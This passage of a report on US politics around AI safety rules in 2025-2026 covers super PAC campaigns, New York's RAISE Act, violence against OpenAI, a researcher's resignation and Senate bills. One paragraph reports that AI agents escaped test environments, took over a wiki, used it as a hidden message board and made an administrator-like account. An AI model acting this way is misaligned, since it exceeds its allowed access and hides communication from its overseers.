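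AI groups also avoided talking about their own industry, according to Americans for Financial Reform, which campaigns for stricter financial rules. In Illinois, Think Big's ads highlighted two Democrats' old votes for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. In Texas, Leading the Future spent more than $700,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, a conservative lawyer running for Congress. The ad promised technology investment and competition with China but never mentioned AI, according to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026).

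Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded the rival Public First network in November 2025. It supports candidates from both parties who want stronger safeguards. Its Democratic arm is Jobs and Democracy, and its Republican arm is Defending Our Values. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, on the condition that the money not pay for election campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million that the network could use in elections.

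The condition on Anthropic's gift limits election spending less than it seems to, because a nonprofit that pays for policy work with one donor's money can spend more of other donors' money on elections. Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from other donors to super PACs without naming those donors, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Opponents who complained about hidden money behind AI regulation had a point here.

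### How New York narrowed the RAISE Act

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target in November 2025. Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, was running for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. He and State Senator Andrew Gounardes had written the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which the legislature passed by large margins in June 2025.

The bill dealt with disasters that killed more than a hundred people or did over $1 billion of damage. It would have made the largest developers test their models and publish the results. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that failed their own safety tests, according to Odd Lots' *Meet the Politician the AI Industry Is Trying to Stop* (2025). That rule was stricter than anything in California's SB 53, but a company could still have trained the model, or fixed it and tested it again. While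 drafting the bill, Bores discussed the text with people in the industry and dropped a requirement for outside audits.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, after getting legislators to agree to weaken it. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that technology lobbyists had negotiated changes that brought it closer to SB 53, arguing that state laws should be uniform. This patchwork argument helped change the text of a moderate law.

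The sponsors' announcement, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), lists these main requirements:

- Large developers must publish detailed safety plans and follow them.
- They must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases under SB 53.
- They must pay fees to fund a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write rules and enforce the law.
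- They can be fined up to $3 million for repeat violations.

The announcement lists no ban on releasing models that fail their tests. It calls the law stronger than California's, but an article in the New York Law Journal (2025) concluded that the law went no further in substance. Both descriptions are defensible, because New York's deadline and fines are tougher, but a developer's main duty in both states is to publish a plan and follow it. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California as a step away from patchwork policy.

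Leading the Future had attacked the bill in different terms when it announced its campaign against Bores. It called the RAISE Act "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the American AI industry, according to Common Dreams. In the same announcement, the super PAC complained about a patchwork of state laws and warned that China could win the race for AI leadership.

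By July 2026 the network supported the final law. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that Vlasto cited this support when he denied that his group opposed state laws. Hochul's amendments had reduced the requirements on companies, but the bill still had the same sponsors and supporters. If the network had objected to the ideology of these people, smaller fines and looser reporting rules would not have resolved the objection. Vlasto may also have praised the law because he could no longer stop it.

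### What the advertisements attacked

Reporters described at least five of the network's attacks on Bores:

| Date | Format | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Video | The RAISE Act, effective altruism and Sam Bankman-Fried |
| January 2026 | Television and online | Bores's former employer and immigration enforcement |
| February 2026 | Social media | Donations from that company's employees |
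| March 2026 | Mailer | Money from Bankman-Fried's political network |
| June 2026 | Television, during a debate | Corporate interests |

The December video was the only one of the five that dealt mainly with AI policy. It claimed that the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork", "CRUSH innovation" and cost New York jobs. It then showed a newspaper report that "proponents of effective altruism" had attended a fundraiser Bores co-hosted for Hochul, followed by Bankman-Fried in an orange prison jumpsuit. Bankman-Fried, the FTX founder, had been a major donor to effective altruism before his fraud conviction.

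The January advertisement was about Palantir, which had a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and employed Bores from 2014 to 2019. Its narrator said, "ICE is powered by Bores' tech. Manhattan is smarter than that," according to Wright in *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*. Federal immigration agents had just killed two people in Minneapolis, and most of the Democrats in the race wanted to abolish ICE.

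Bores said he had never worked on the ICE contract and had left Palantir because of it. His campaign demanded in a letter that Think Big withdraw the advertisement. City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) notes that the controversy over the contract began well before he left, which weakens his account somewhat. But the attack was odd coming from a network that a Palantir co-founder, Lonsdale, was helping to fund. Vlasto replied that Lonsdale had given to the network's Republican arm, not to Think Big.

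In March, Think Big brought up Bankman-Fried again in a mailer accusing Bores of receiving more than $100,000 from Bankman-Fried's political network, a figure that state filings support, according to TokenPost's *Think Big PAC Targets NY Congressional Candidate Alex Bores*. In June, an advertisement from the industry's super PAC network called Bores "bought and sold" by corporate interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

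Bores did have financial ties to the AI safety movement. In the last quarter of 2025 he raised about $420,000 from donors connected with AI safety groups, many of which had grown out of EA, and another $364,000 from employees of large AI companies. Think Big could have run an honest advertisement about these donations and asked what the donors wanted. It focused on a convicted fraudster instead, probably because far more voters knew who he was.

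Bores's supporters also discredited their opponents by association. The first ad Public First ran for him said that "right-wing billionaires" were trying to buy the seat. Another ad, which aired after Think Big's during the June debate, had a robotic voice introduce itself as an AI super PAC funded by Trump's "megadonors". Neither side relied on arguments about whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

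### "Doomer" in the press and in advertisements

Leading the Future's staff used the label "doomer" freely with reporters. In January, Vlasto told City & State that Bores had pushed his legislation to please "ideologically motivated doomer supporters". In a magazine profile in March, he described Bores as part of a "doomer" ecosystem. Jesse Hunt, another strategist for the network, asked CNN "How doomer do we get here" and warned against policymakers who "fall prey to fringe ideology".

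None of the advertisements in the table is reported to have used the word "doomer" or mentioned extinction, a pause or a ban. The reports do not include a full transcript of every mailer and online video, so the word may have appeared somewhere, but the network plainly did not spend its money on that message. Two of the five advertisements used a version of the argument about donors, but cited a financial crime instead of the fear of AI.

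Vlasto said his group chose ICE because it was a potent issue in a Democratic primary and the group would "run the campaign that's most effective". He evidently did not think attacking people who fear AI would be as effective. A 2025 Gallup survey that Wright cites suggests why, since 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. An attack using the word "doomer" would have meant little to voters who had never heard it and might have drawn sympathy from others.

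The December video may have been aimed at legislators rather than voters. Adam Billen of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 1047 under the name Encode Justice, thought the network wanted to "scare other legislators into submission", first by showing that it attacked people who regulate AI and then by showing how harsh the attacks could be. The spending fits his theory, since Think Big spent nearly $120,000 on the December video, six months before the primary, and $326,000 on the ICE advertisement that followed.

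The video could also have made Hochul more nervous about the RAISE Act, because it linked her own fundraiser to EA while she was deciding what to do about the bill. But the known changes brought the bill closer to California's SB 53, as the lobbyists had asked, and opponents had also called the senator behind that law a doomer. If Hochul had wanted to avoid that association, she would have had little reason to copy his law.

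### Why did Bores lose?

The Leading the Future network spent about $8 million against Bores. AI safety groups spent more than $18 million to support him, including roughly $12 million from Public First, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. Other published totals differ by a few million dollars, but all show his supporters outspending the network by about two to one.

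On June 23, 2026, Bores finished a close second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won 39 percent of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supported a data center moratorium. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that on election night Lasher told the AI companies that had spent so much on the race, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

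The simplest explanation for Bores's defeat is that the $8 million of attacks on him worked. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, accused Bores's allies of spinning an embarrassing defeat. "You only need to spin when you don't succeed," he told Politico. The race was close, so the attacks on Bores's work at Palantir could have lost him the few thousand votes he needed, especially in a district so hostile to ICE.

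But as Rogelberg points out, it is hard to say whether PAC spending decides any election. Lasher was expected to win anyway. He had been an aide to Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman he was running to replace, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million to support him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores.

Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, who had worked on SB 1047, told Axios in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the attacks had helped Bores. He said Bores had been polling in single digits before the network got involved, and that the backlash took him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* also said that Bores had not been close to the front and that becoming a target had helped him. It is less clear how much of his later rise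 came from sympathy and how much from the $18 million. Candidates in a crowded race also tend to gain support once undecided voters start to pay attention.

The campaign did little to protect the industry from regulation, whatever its effect on Bores. The man who beat Bores had backed the same safety law and also wanted to halt data center construction, which put him closer than Bores to the people who wanted AI stopped. Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047 who had since advised the Trump White House and was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it was not "crazy" to think Leading the Future should have supported Bores.

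The network's election-night statement left out Bores's name and promised support for "strong and smart guardrails". According to Politico, a person familiar with the network's strategy said it was unlikely to attack another candidate on the same scale. On the same day in Utah, Doug Fiefia, who had defied the White House over his AI bill, won his Republican primary, so the threat of retaliation looked weaker in both parties.

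### The November results

By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, according to CNBC. A win rate like this is weak evidence of influence, because a super PAC can raise it by supporting candidates who are almost certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 of the 2026 races in which they were favorites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

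Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, thought the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centers and AI. The network may have chosen safe seats because it was wary of public anger, but it may also have wanted grateful allies in Congress.

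The network spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, more than it spent on any other competitive race. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline" (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Candidates backed by the network also lost competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina. The network's best result outside safe seats was in Florida, where the Democrat Jared Moskowitz beat a Republican whom Public First had supported.

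The candidates Public First supported had mixed results. The winners included Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, who was elected to Congress from San Francisco, and three other Democrats, who won House seats in Colorado, Ohio and Pennsylvania. Four of the Republicans it supported lost, but Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska kept his seat.

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so wins and losses by candidates in both networks partly reflect a national swing. The table counts the 13 candidates whose results Gage lists for the two networks, leaving out Leading the Future's safe seats:

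| Network | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

Guessing that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for 12 of the 13 candidates, while guessing that Public First's candidates would win and Leading the Future's would lose would have been right for only 8. The sample is small and some seats were safer than others, but it offers no sign that either network's money mattered as much as the swing.

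Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, two newer groups that want to make AI industry money a political liability, opposed candidates on 11 occasions, and the candidate lost every time. Their record has the same problem, because ten of the 11 were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans.

Wiener's victory is also weak evidence about the effect of money, since San Francisco was almost certain to elect a Democrat. Years of attacks on him as an ally of doomers did not prevent his election, but his result can't show how well those attacks would work in a swing district, because Public First supported him and San Francisco's voters are unusually liberal.

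Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent, according to Stan. In October, even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Super PACs that favored light regulation were also outspent by those that wanted stricter rules or opposed the industry's influence, $27.9 million to $44.4 million by Gage's count.

### The votes on data centers

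Voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers in November and sided against the industry in 40. Almost 20 were in Ohio. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Some measures imposed a moratorium or permanent ban on data centers, while others set conditions. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, and Perry, Ohio, put limits on large technology companies that sought tax breaks, according to a Semafor report quoted by Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*.

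These votes had little to do with human extinction. Most objections to data centers are local, and a developer that one town rejects can build elsewhere. The places that voted were also not typical, because a measure usually reaches the ballot only where residents are already angry.

Still, the results make it hard to argue that voters automatically reject a politician linked to calls for a halt. In an exit poll cited by Gage, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centers were a major or crucial factor in their vote. In a survey earlier in the year, AI ranked only 29th among 39 issues, according to Rogelberg. The two questions aren't comparable, because the exit poll asked about AI and data centers together and didn't ask voters to weigh them against dozens of other issues.

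Leading the Future had tens of millions of dollars to spend on defending AI, but it promoted its candidates by talking about health insurance and competition with China. Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers, according to the report that Merchant quotes.

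## Did violence and louder calls for a halt in 2025 and 2026 set moderate bills back?

From November 2025, opponents of AI regulation could link it to violence as well as to donors and beliefs. That month, callers told the police that a co-founder of Stop AI was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices. In April 2026, a man who feared human extinction allegedly threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In September, a researcher's warning that AI could soon kill everyone reached a very large audience. If radicals damage moderates, the damage should be easiest to find in the months after these events. For example, sponsors might have withdrawn safety bills, or legislators might have cited the violence when they voted no.

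### The lockdown at OpenAI's offices

OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers reported a threat involving Sam Kirchner, 27. He and Guido Reichstadter had started Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, the year before. According to Goldman, Kirchner disappeared after allegedly assaulting Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders, during an internal dispute in which Kirchner reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He was still missing the following April. Goldman does not describe an attack on any office.

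Stop AI later said that it had removed both founders in 2025 and had always been nonviolent, but it had been much more confrontational than PauseAI. The month of the lockdown, a member of its defense team served Altman with a subpoena while he was onstage at a San Francisco theater. In early December, Reichstadter went to jail for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

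### The attack on Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set an exterior gate on fire. Less than an hour later, a man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from a Houston suburb, with incendiary devices and a jug of kerosene (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*). According to the federal complaint, he told security guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

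He was also carrying a document about "our impending extinction" that threatened Altman. He allegedly wrote in it that if he was going to tell others to kill, he had to "lead by example". Federal prosecutors charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives, and San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, announced state charges including attempted murder.

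Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years earlier. PauseAI said he had no role in the group and had posted 34 messages on the server. It said none explicitly called for violence, though it had flagged one as "ambiguous". In December 2025 he had written, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act," which could equally mean a protest or a crime. He had also joined Stop AI's online forum, where he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI said that someone answered with a firm yes and that he then stopped posting there, several months before the attack.

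Anyone could join these forums, so his ties to the two organizations were slight. He seems to have been closer to their ideas. If the document is genuine, he attacked Altman because he thought AI would kill everyone, the same belief that leads peaceful campaigners to ask for a halt.

### Who blamed the "doomers"

Two days after the attack, Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor and White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that "doomers" needed to "take a serious look at what they have helped incite". OpenAI's Chris Lehane also blamed their rhetoric. Users replied to Krishnan that AI executives had often warned of disaster too, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*.

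Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had warned since 2024 that somebody might try to kill an AI developer, made the most detailed accusation. She told Goldman that nobody should be surprised if prominent people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky drove someone to "extreme action" by repeatedly warning of imminent extinction. She acknowledged that Holly Elmore of PauseAI US never advocates violence, but argued that apocalyptic language can radicalize young, anxious followers without an explicit call for it. She considered the November lockdown a warning sign that campaigners had ignored.

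Jenkins and Altman were more careful about whom they blamed. Jenkins asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI but did not single out a movement. In a blog post hours after the attack, Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". He had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so he would have had difficulty arguing that nobody should mention the risk.

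PauseAI, Stop AI and the Future of Life Institute all condemned the violence. Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on risks from advanced AI, rejected the idea that AI safety advocates were to blame. But he also said that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action, and that preventing radicalization had to be "an active, ongoing effort". He thus conceded part of Weiss-Blatt's case, but not her view of who was responsible.

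Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing groups that want to destroy technology violently with those that want regulation or a pause. He thought it wrong to blame an attack on the mere existence of campaign groups, and thought that ignoring such groups could make violence more likely. He gave the example of the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about new machines. If he is right, a legislature that rejected a safety bill because of the firebombing might add to the resentment behind such attacks.

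Threats also had sources other than fear of extinction. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city council member who had backed a data center in his district. Gibson said he found a note reading "No data centers" under his doormat, though the police did not confirm a motive. The Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton group that tracks political violence, counted at least six cases in a year in which local officials were threatened or harassed over AI policy or data centers.

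### What happened to bills afterward

Krishnan, a federal official, linked the attack to "doomers" in his post but did not mention any bill. The table lists five important developments in AI legislation after the lockdown, with the explanations for them from earlier sections.

| Date | Proposal | What happened | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Preemption in the defense bill | Leaders in Congress dropped it | Objections from both parties |
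| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Hochul signed a weaker version | Lobbyists wanted it to match SB 53 |
| May 2026 | Colorado's AI discrimination law | Legislators replaced it with a weaker one | Business costs and a lawsuit |
| June 2026 | Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Sponsors released a draft with safety duties | A deal that traded federal rules for preemption |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Sponsors introduced the safety duties separately | The larger draft met wide opposition |

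Two of these outcomes came soon after the violence, but the timing alone is weak evidence that it caused them. Colorado weakened its law a month after the firebombing, but its governor had wanted changes since 2024, and the law dealt with loans and job applications. New York weakened its RAISE Act a month after the lockdown, but Governor Hochul's changes brought the bill closer to SB 53, which is itself a law about catastrophic risks.

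The two federal proposals are better evidence. Less than two months after the firebombing, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed making AI companies plan for the danger that a model might escape human control. If the attack had made it politically risky to raise that fear, Obernolte would have had a good reason to leave it out of his draft. Critics of the draft objected mainly to its preemption of state laws.

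Opponents of regulation also made little visible use of the violence. President Trump's December order against state AI laws, signed a few weeks after the lockdown, left out an earlier draft's passage about fear. The super PAC network Leading the Future, whose founding backers included OpenAI's president, was attacking Alex Bores throughout this period. None of the five attacks on him that reporters described was about the lockdown or the firebombing, although the last appeared two months after the attack on Altman. The network may have thought that using the violence would be tasteless, or that the violence was too hard to connect with Bores.

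A legislator may still have cited the attack in a hearing or a private meeting. Someone would have to search the transcripts of Congress and the state legislatures to find out, and private meetings have no transcripts. Even a clear reference would not show that the attack had changed a vote, because politicians often add vivid examples to positions they already hold.

The violence may have hurt PauseAI's own lobbying more than it hurt the moderate bills. Elmore was traveling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened, and she had to answer reporters' questions about a man she had never worked with. She told Goldman that her group was "being really smeared".

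This comparison can rule out a collapse in support for moderate bills, but it could easily miss a smaller loss. Suppose ten safety bills were pending and the attack cut each one's chance of passing from 30 percent to 20 percent. On average, two would pass instead of three. But if the outcomes were independent, three or more would still pass about a third of the time, and an observer would see no damage.

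### Jacob Coxon's warning

On the night of September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in a long thread on X. He had worked there for six weeks after nearly three years at OpenAI. In *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, Stauffer (2026) reports Coxon's warning that AI able to improve itself repeatedly could wipe out humanity "by the end of the decade". More than a hundred million people read the post within a day, according to Goertzel (2026) in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*.

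Prominent people in the industry then added to the alarm. Evan Hubinger, a senior employee at Anthropic, supported Coxon and put the chance of extinction from AI above 10 percent. Altman said OpenAI would not go public that year "given everything happening with safety". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay that the industry should "slow down" and that the largest companies should be allowed to coordinate the slowdown. His proposal was milder than PauseAI's, because a company that slows down can still train larger models.

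Coxon's post also appeared during a run of safety failures. Moody (2026), writing in Techdirt the day after the post, described three major incidents in which AI agents had escaped closed test environments and done things nobody had authorized. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki, used it as a message board while solving tasks, and made an account that looked like the administrator's. OpenAI appears to have known about this for months before disclosing it. Moody disliked the word "rogue" for such agents because it makes them sound human, but thought the incidents raised serious problems.

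Several things could therefore explain what Congress did that month. A senator who decided in mid-September to support a safety bill could have been reacting to Coxon, Amodei's essay, the wiki or all three. The incidents would have given Congress grounds to consider testing and reporting rules even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

### The charge of a staged campaign

The conservative site Legal Insurrection published Stauffer's article two days after the post. In the headline, the site asked whether the threat was real or a "PR stunt" and noted that the warnings coincided with a push for new regulations. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, expanded on the accusation five days later. He called Coxon a "long-time AGI doomer" who had belonged to the effective altruist network before joining either company, and described his resignation as part of a well-orchestrated media strategy. But he thought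 Coxon's fear was sincere.

Citing unnamed sources, Pirate Wires reported on September 24 that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many AI safety advocates, had been booking Coxon's interviews, although he had said he was not working with any outside organization. One source said the firm had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, to coincide with Coxon's announcement, according to a post that SmokingJoe (2026) copied in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* on the forum Free Republic. The conservative site RedState repeated the accusation the next day in Smith (2026), *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*.

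If the report is accurate, Coxon misled the public about the help he received, and people have good reason to trust him less. His publicity would also be directly connected to advocacy for a ban, because Soares co-wrote the book calling for a worldwide halt. But companies, unions and charities all hire publicists, and a publicist's involvement doesn't show that a warning is false. It has even less to do with whether an AI company should have to report that its agents broke into somebody else's website.

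Criticism also came from the left. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026), published in The American Prospect, argued that Coxon had caused "mass panic" and that this was the most hostile setting for good policy. It said Congress should use existing laws. It also suggested that AI companies wanted a slowdown because they were spending too much money, and argued that letting them coordinate would create a cartel. The cartel objection is a serious one to Amodei's proposal, because rivals that agree to slow down can also protect their profits. It applies much less to a law that makes each company submit its models for testing.

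### Trump turns on the "doomers"

President Trump attacked the warnings himself. *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026) reported that by September 14 he had rejected calls for AI safety rules three times in three days. The next day, *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) described what the headline called Trump's "war on AI doomers". On September 24, the same day as the Pirate Wires report, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that the president's allies were trying to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism".

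This is the clearest evidence in three years that President Trump had taken up the argument. Ten months earlier, he had argued against state AI laws by citing China, "woke" AI and a patchwork of rules. His position on regulation was older, however. He had already signed an order against state AI laws, and his White House had helped defeat a transparency bill in Utah months before Coxon became known outside the industry.

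The attacks on Amodei put him out of favor only briefly. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's man of the moment*, wrote on September 28 that Amodei had gone from the target of a "MAGA smear campaign" to a guest at a private White House dinner with Trump. Amodei ran one of the country's most important AI companies, so Trump needed his cooperation, whatever the president thought of his warnings.

### Two bills reach the Senate floor

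On September 15, a week after Coxon's post, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The alarm had at least made some senators impatient to pass something, although The American Prospect considered it bad for policy.

The next day, John Kennedy, a conservative Republican from Louisiana, asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, which news reports called a "kill switch" bill. He asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate act quickly unless a member objects. Rand Paul of Kentucky, also a Republican, objected (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI 'kill switch' bill killed by Rand Paul*). According to Bolt (2026), in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI 'Kill Switch' Bill*, Paul cited risks and thought people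 needed to understand AI regulation better first. Two years earlier, opponents of SB 1047 had made its shutdown rule, which they also called a kill switch, one of their main targets.

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried the same procedure on September 29 with a more detailed bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes what it would have done:

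- A new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls.
- Developers of the most advanced models would have to write safety plans.
- They would have to give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release.
- They would have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

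A company that wanted to release a model on November 15 would have had to give the board access by October 1. It could have kept training its next model in the meantime. The bill was stricter than California's SB 53, which requires no review before release, but most of the bill's deadlines for reporting incidents were looser. It was moderate regulation, although the board would have had wide discretion over the standards and could have made them much more demanding.

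Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate commerce committee, objected that the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He wanted any federal standard to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws", and he presented AI as a race with China. He also said Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". None of these reasons was about Coxon, effective altruism or people who wanted a halt. Cruz said he shared concerns about the warnings on AI safety and was working on a bill about catastrophic risk with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the majority leader.

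Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, had reported on September 11 that the senators in those talks disagreed about how far to go. On the morning of Warner's request, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that Cruz and Klobuchar considered the talks stalled. Cruz said he was frustrated that a committee could not take up the bill until after the election.

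### Did the slowdown calls hurt Warner's bill?

They probably helped bring it to the floor. The bill was too new to have a number, and senators defended it by pointing to that month's events. Warner said he had not spoken to any member of either party who doubted the need to act. Andy Kim of New Jersey cited the safety incidents that companies had disclosed in recent weeks. Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked whether companies heading for the largest stock offerings in history would regulate themselves when their investors wanted profits. The senators relied more on the incidents and the companies' motives than on anyone's demand for a halt.

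Cruz's complaint about haste is the only one of his objections that the alarm might have caused. Warner was asking the Senate to pass a bill that had not gone through a committee, and he might not have tried this in a calmer month. Cruz had already made his other arguments, about state laws and competition with China, during the fight over the 2025 moratorium, when Coxon still worked at OpenAI.

Cruz also blocked a bill unrelated to catastrophe. On September 30 he stopped Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican, from passing a bill that would let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Blackburn had helped defeat his moratorium the year before. His two objections in two days suggest he wanted to control AI legislation in the Senate, whatever fear had prompted a bill.

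One senator's objection is also poor evidence about support for a bill, because a single objection blocks unanimous consent no matter how many senators are in favor. Warner's request did not show how many Republicans would have voted for his bill, or how many of them Trump's attacks on "doomers" had scared off.

Some Republicans had publicly moved toward regulation. On the day of Warner's request, Hawley wrote in The Washington Post that companies should have to submit models for national security testing before release, and he said he would introduce a bill on their liability. Thom Tillis of North Carolina talked about certification, but under rules the industry would set for itself. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) noted in mid-September that agreement was elusive while Trump remained opposed to regulation. The warnings may have hardened his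 opposition, which is the most plausible way they could have harmed moderate bills. Nobody can measure this effect by comparing September with August, because the warnings were also making other politicians more willing to act.

### The White House accord

While Cruz was blocking Warner's bill, Trump was meeting the heads of the largest AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page agreement that day, described in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump called it "morally binding". Unlike Warner's bill, it included no regulator with the power to enforce safety standards, so it resembled the voluntary promises seven companies made to Biden's White House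 in 2023.

Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. When a reporter asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people."

The accord gave politicians an alternative to passing a law. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, praised the industry's statement of principles outside the White House and promised further deliberation, but did not commit to legislation. If the September warnings produced the accord, they may have made a binding law less urgent for Republicans.

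Even so, the accord went further than Trump had been willing to go two weeks earlier, when he said that a strong, smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. It also acknowledges that Congress or regulators might eventually have good reason to make its steps legally binding, which supporters of Warner's bill could quote back at the administration. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Warner said on October 1 that he would keep pushing his bill, though he expected Congress to be away until after the November elections.

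## What do experiments show about extreme demands and support for moderate ones?

Too few AI bills were pending after the violence of 2025 and 2026 to show whether moderate regulation had lost a little support. Experiments can detect smaller changes. Researchers describe a radical campaign to one randomly chosen group of people and a milder campaign to another, then ask both groups how much they support the same moderate organization. Any difference is a radical flank effect, the positive or negative effect of a movement's more extreme wing on support for its moderate wing.

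Most of this research is about climate and animal rights. Nearly all of it varies what protesters do, such as marching or smashing windows, and keeps their demands the same. Advocates of an AI ban mostly make a radical demand by lawful means, so only a small part of the research applies directly to them.

### Contrast and contamination

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term after studying donations to seven major American civil rights organizations from the 1950s to 1970. He found that moderate groups gained support when radical action was at its height. Waging Nonviolence (2022) gives the usual explanation, that a moderate group seems reasonable next to an extreme one, which psychologists call contrast. Someone who has just heard a demand to halt AI worldwide might think it modest to ask a company to publish a safety plan.

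The opposite mechanism is contamination, which psychologists call assimilation. People treat radicals and moderates as one movement, and their dislike of the radicals spreads to the moderates. Opponents who call a disclosure law the work of "doomers" are trying to produce this effect.

Contrast and contamination can happen at once, and a survey measures only their net effect. If six people in a hundred start supporting a moderate proposal because of contrast and five stop because of contamination, support rises by one point, and the researcher sees almost no effect.

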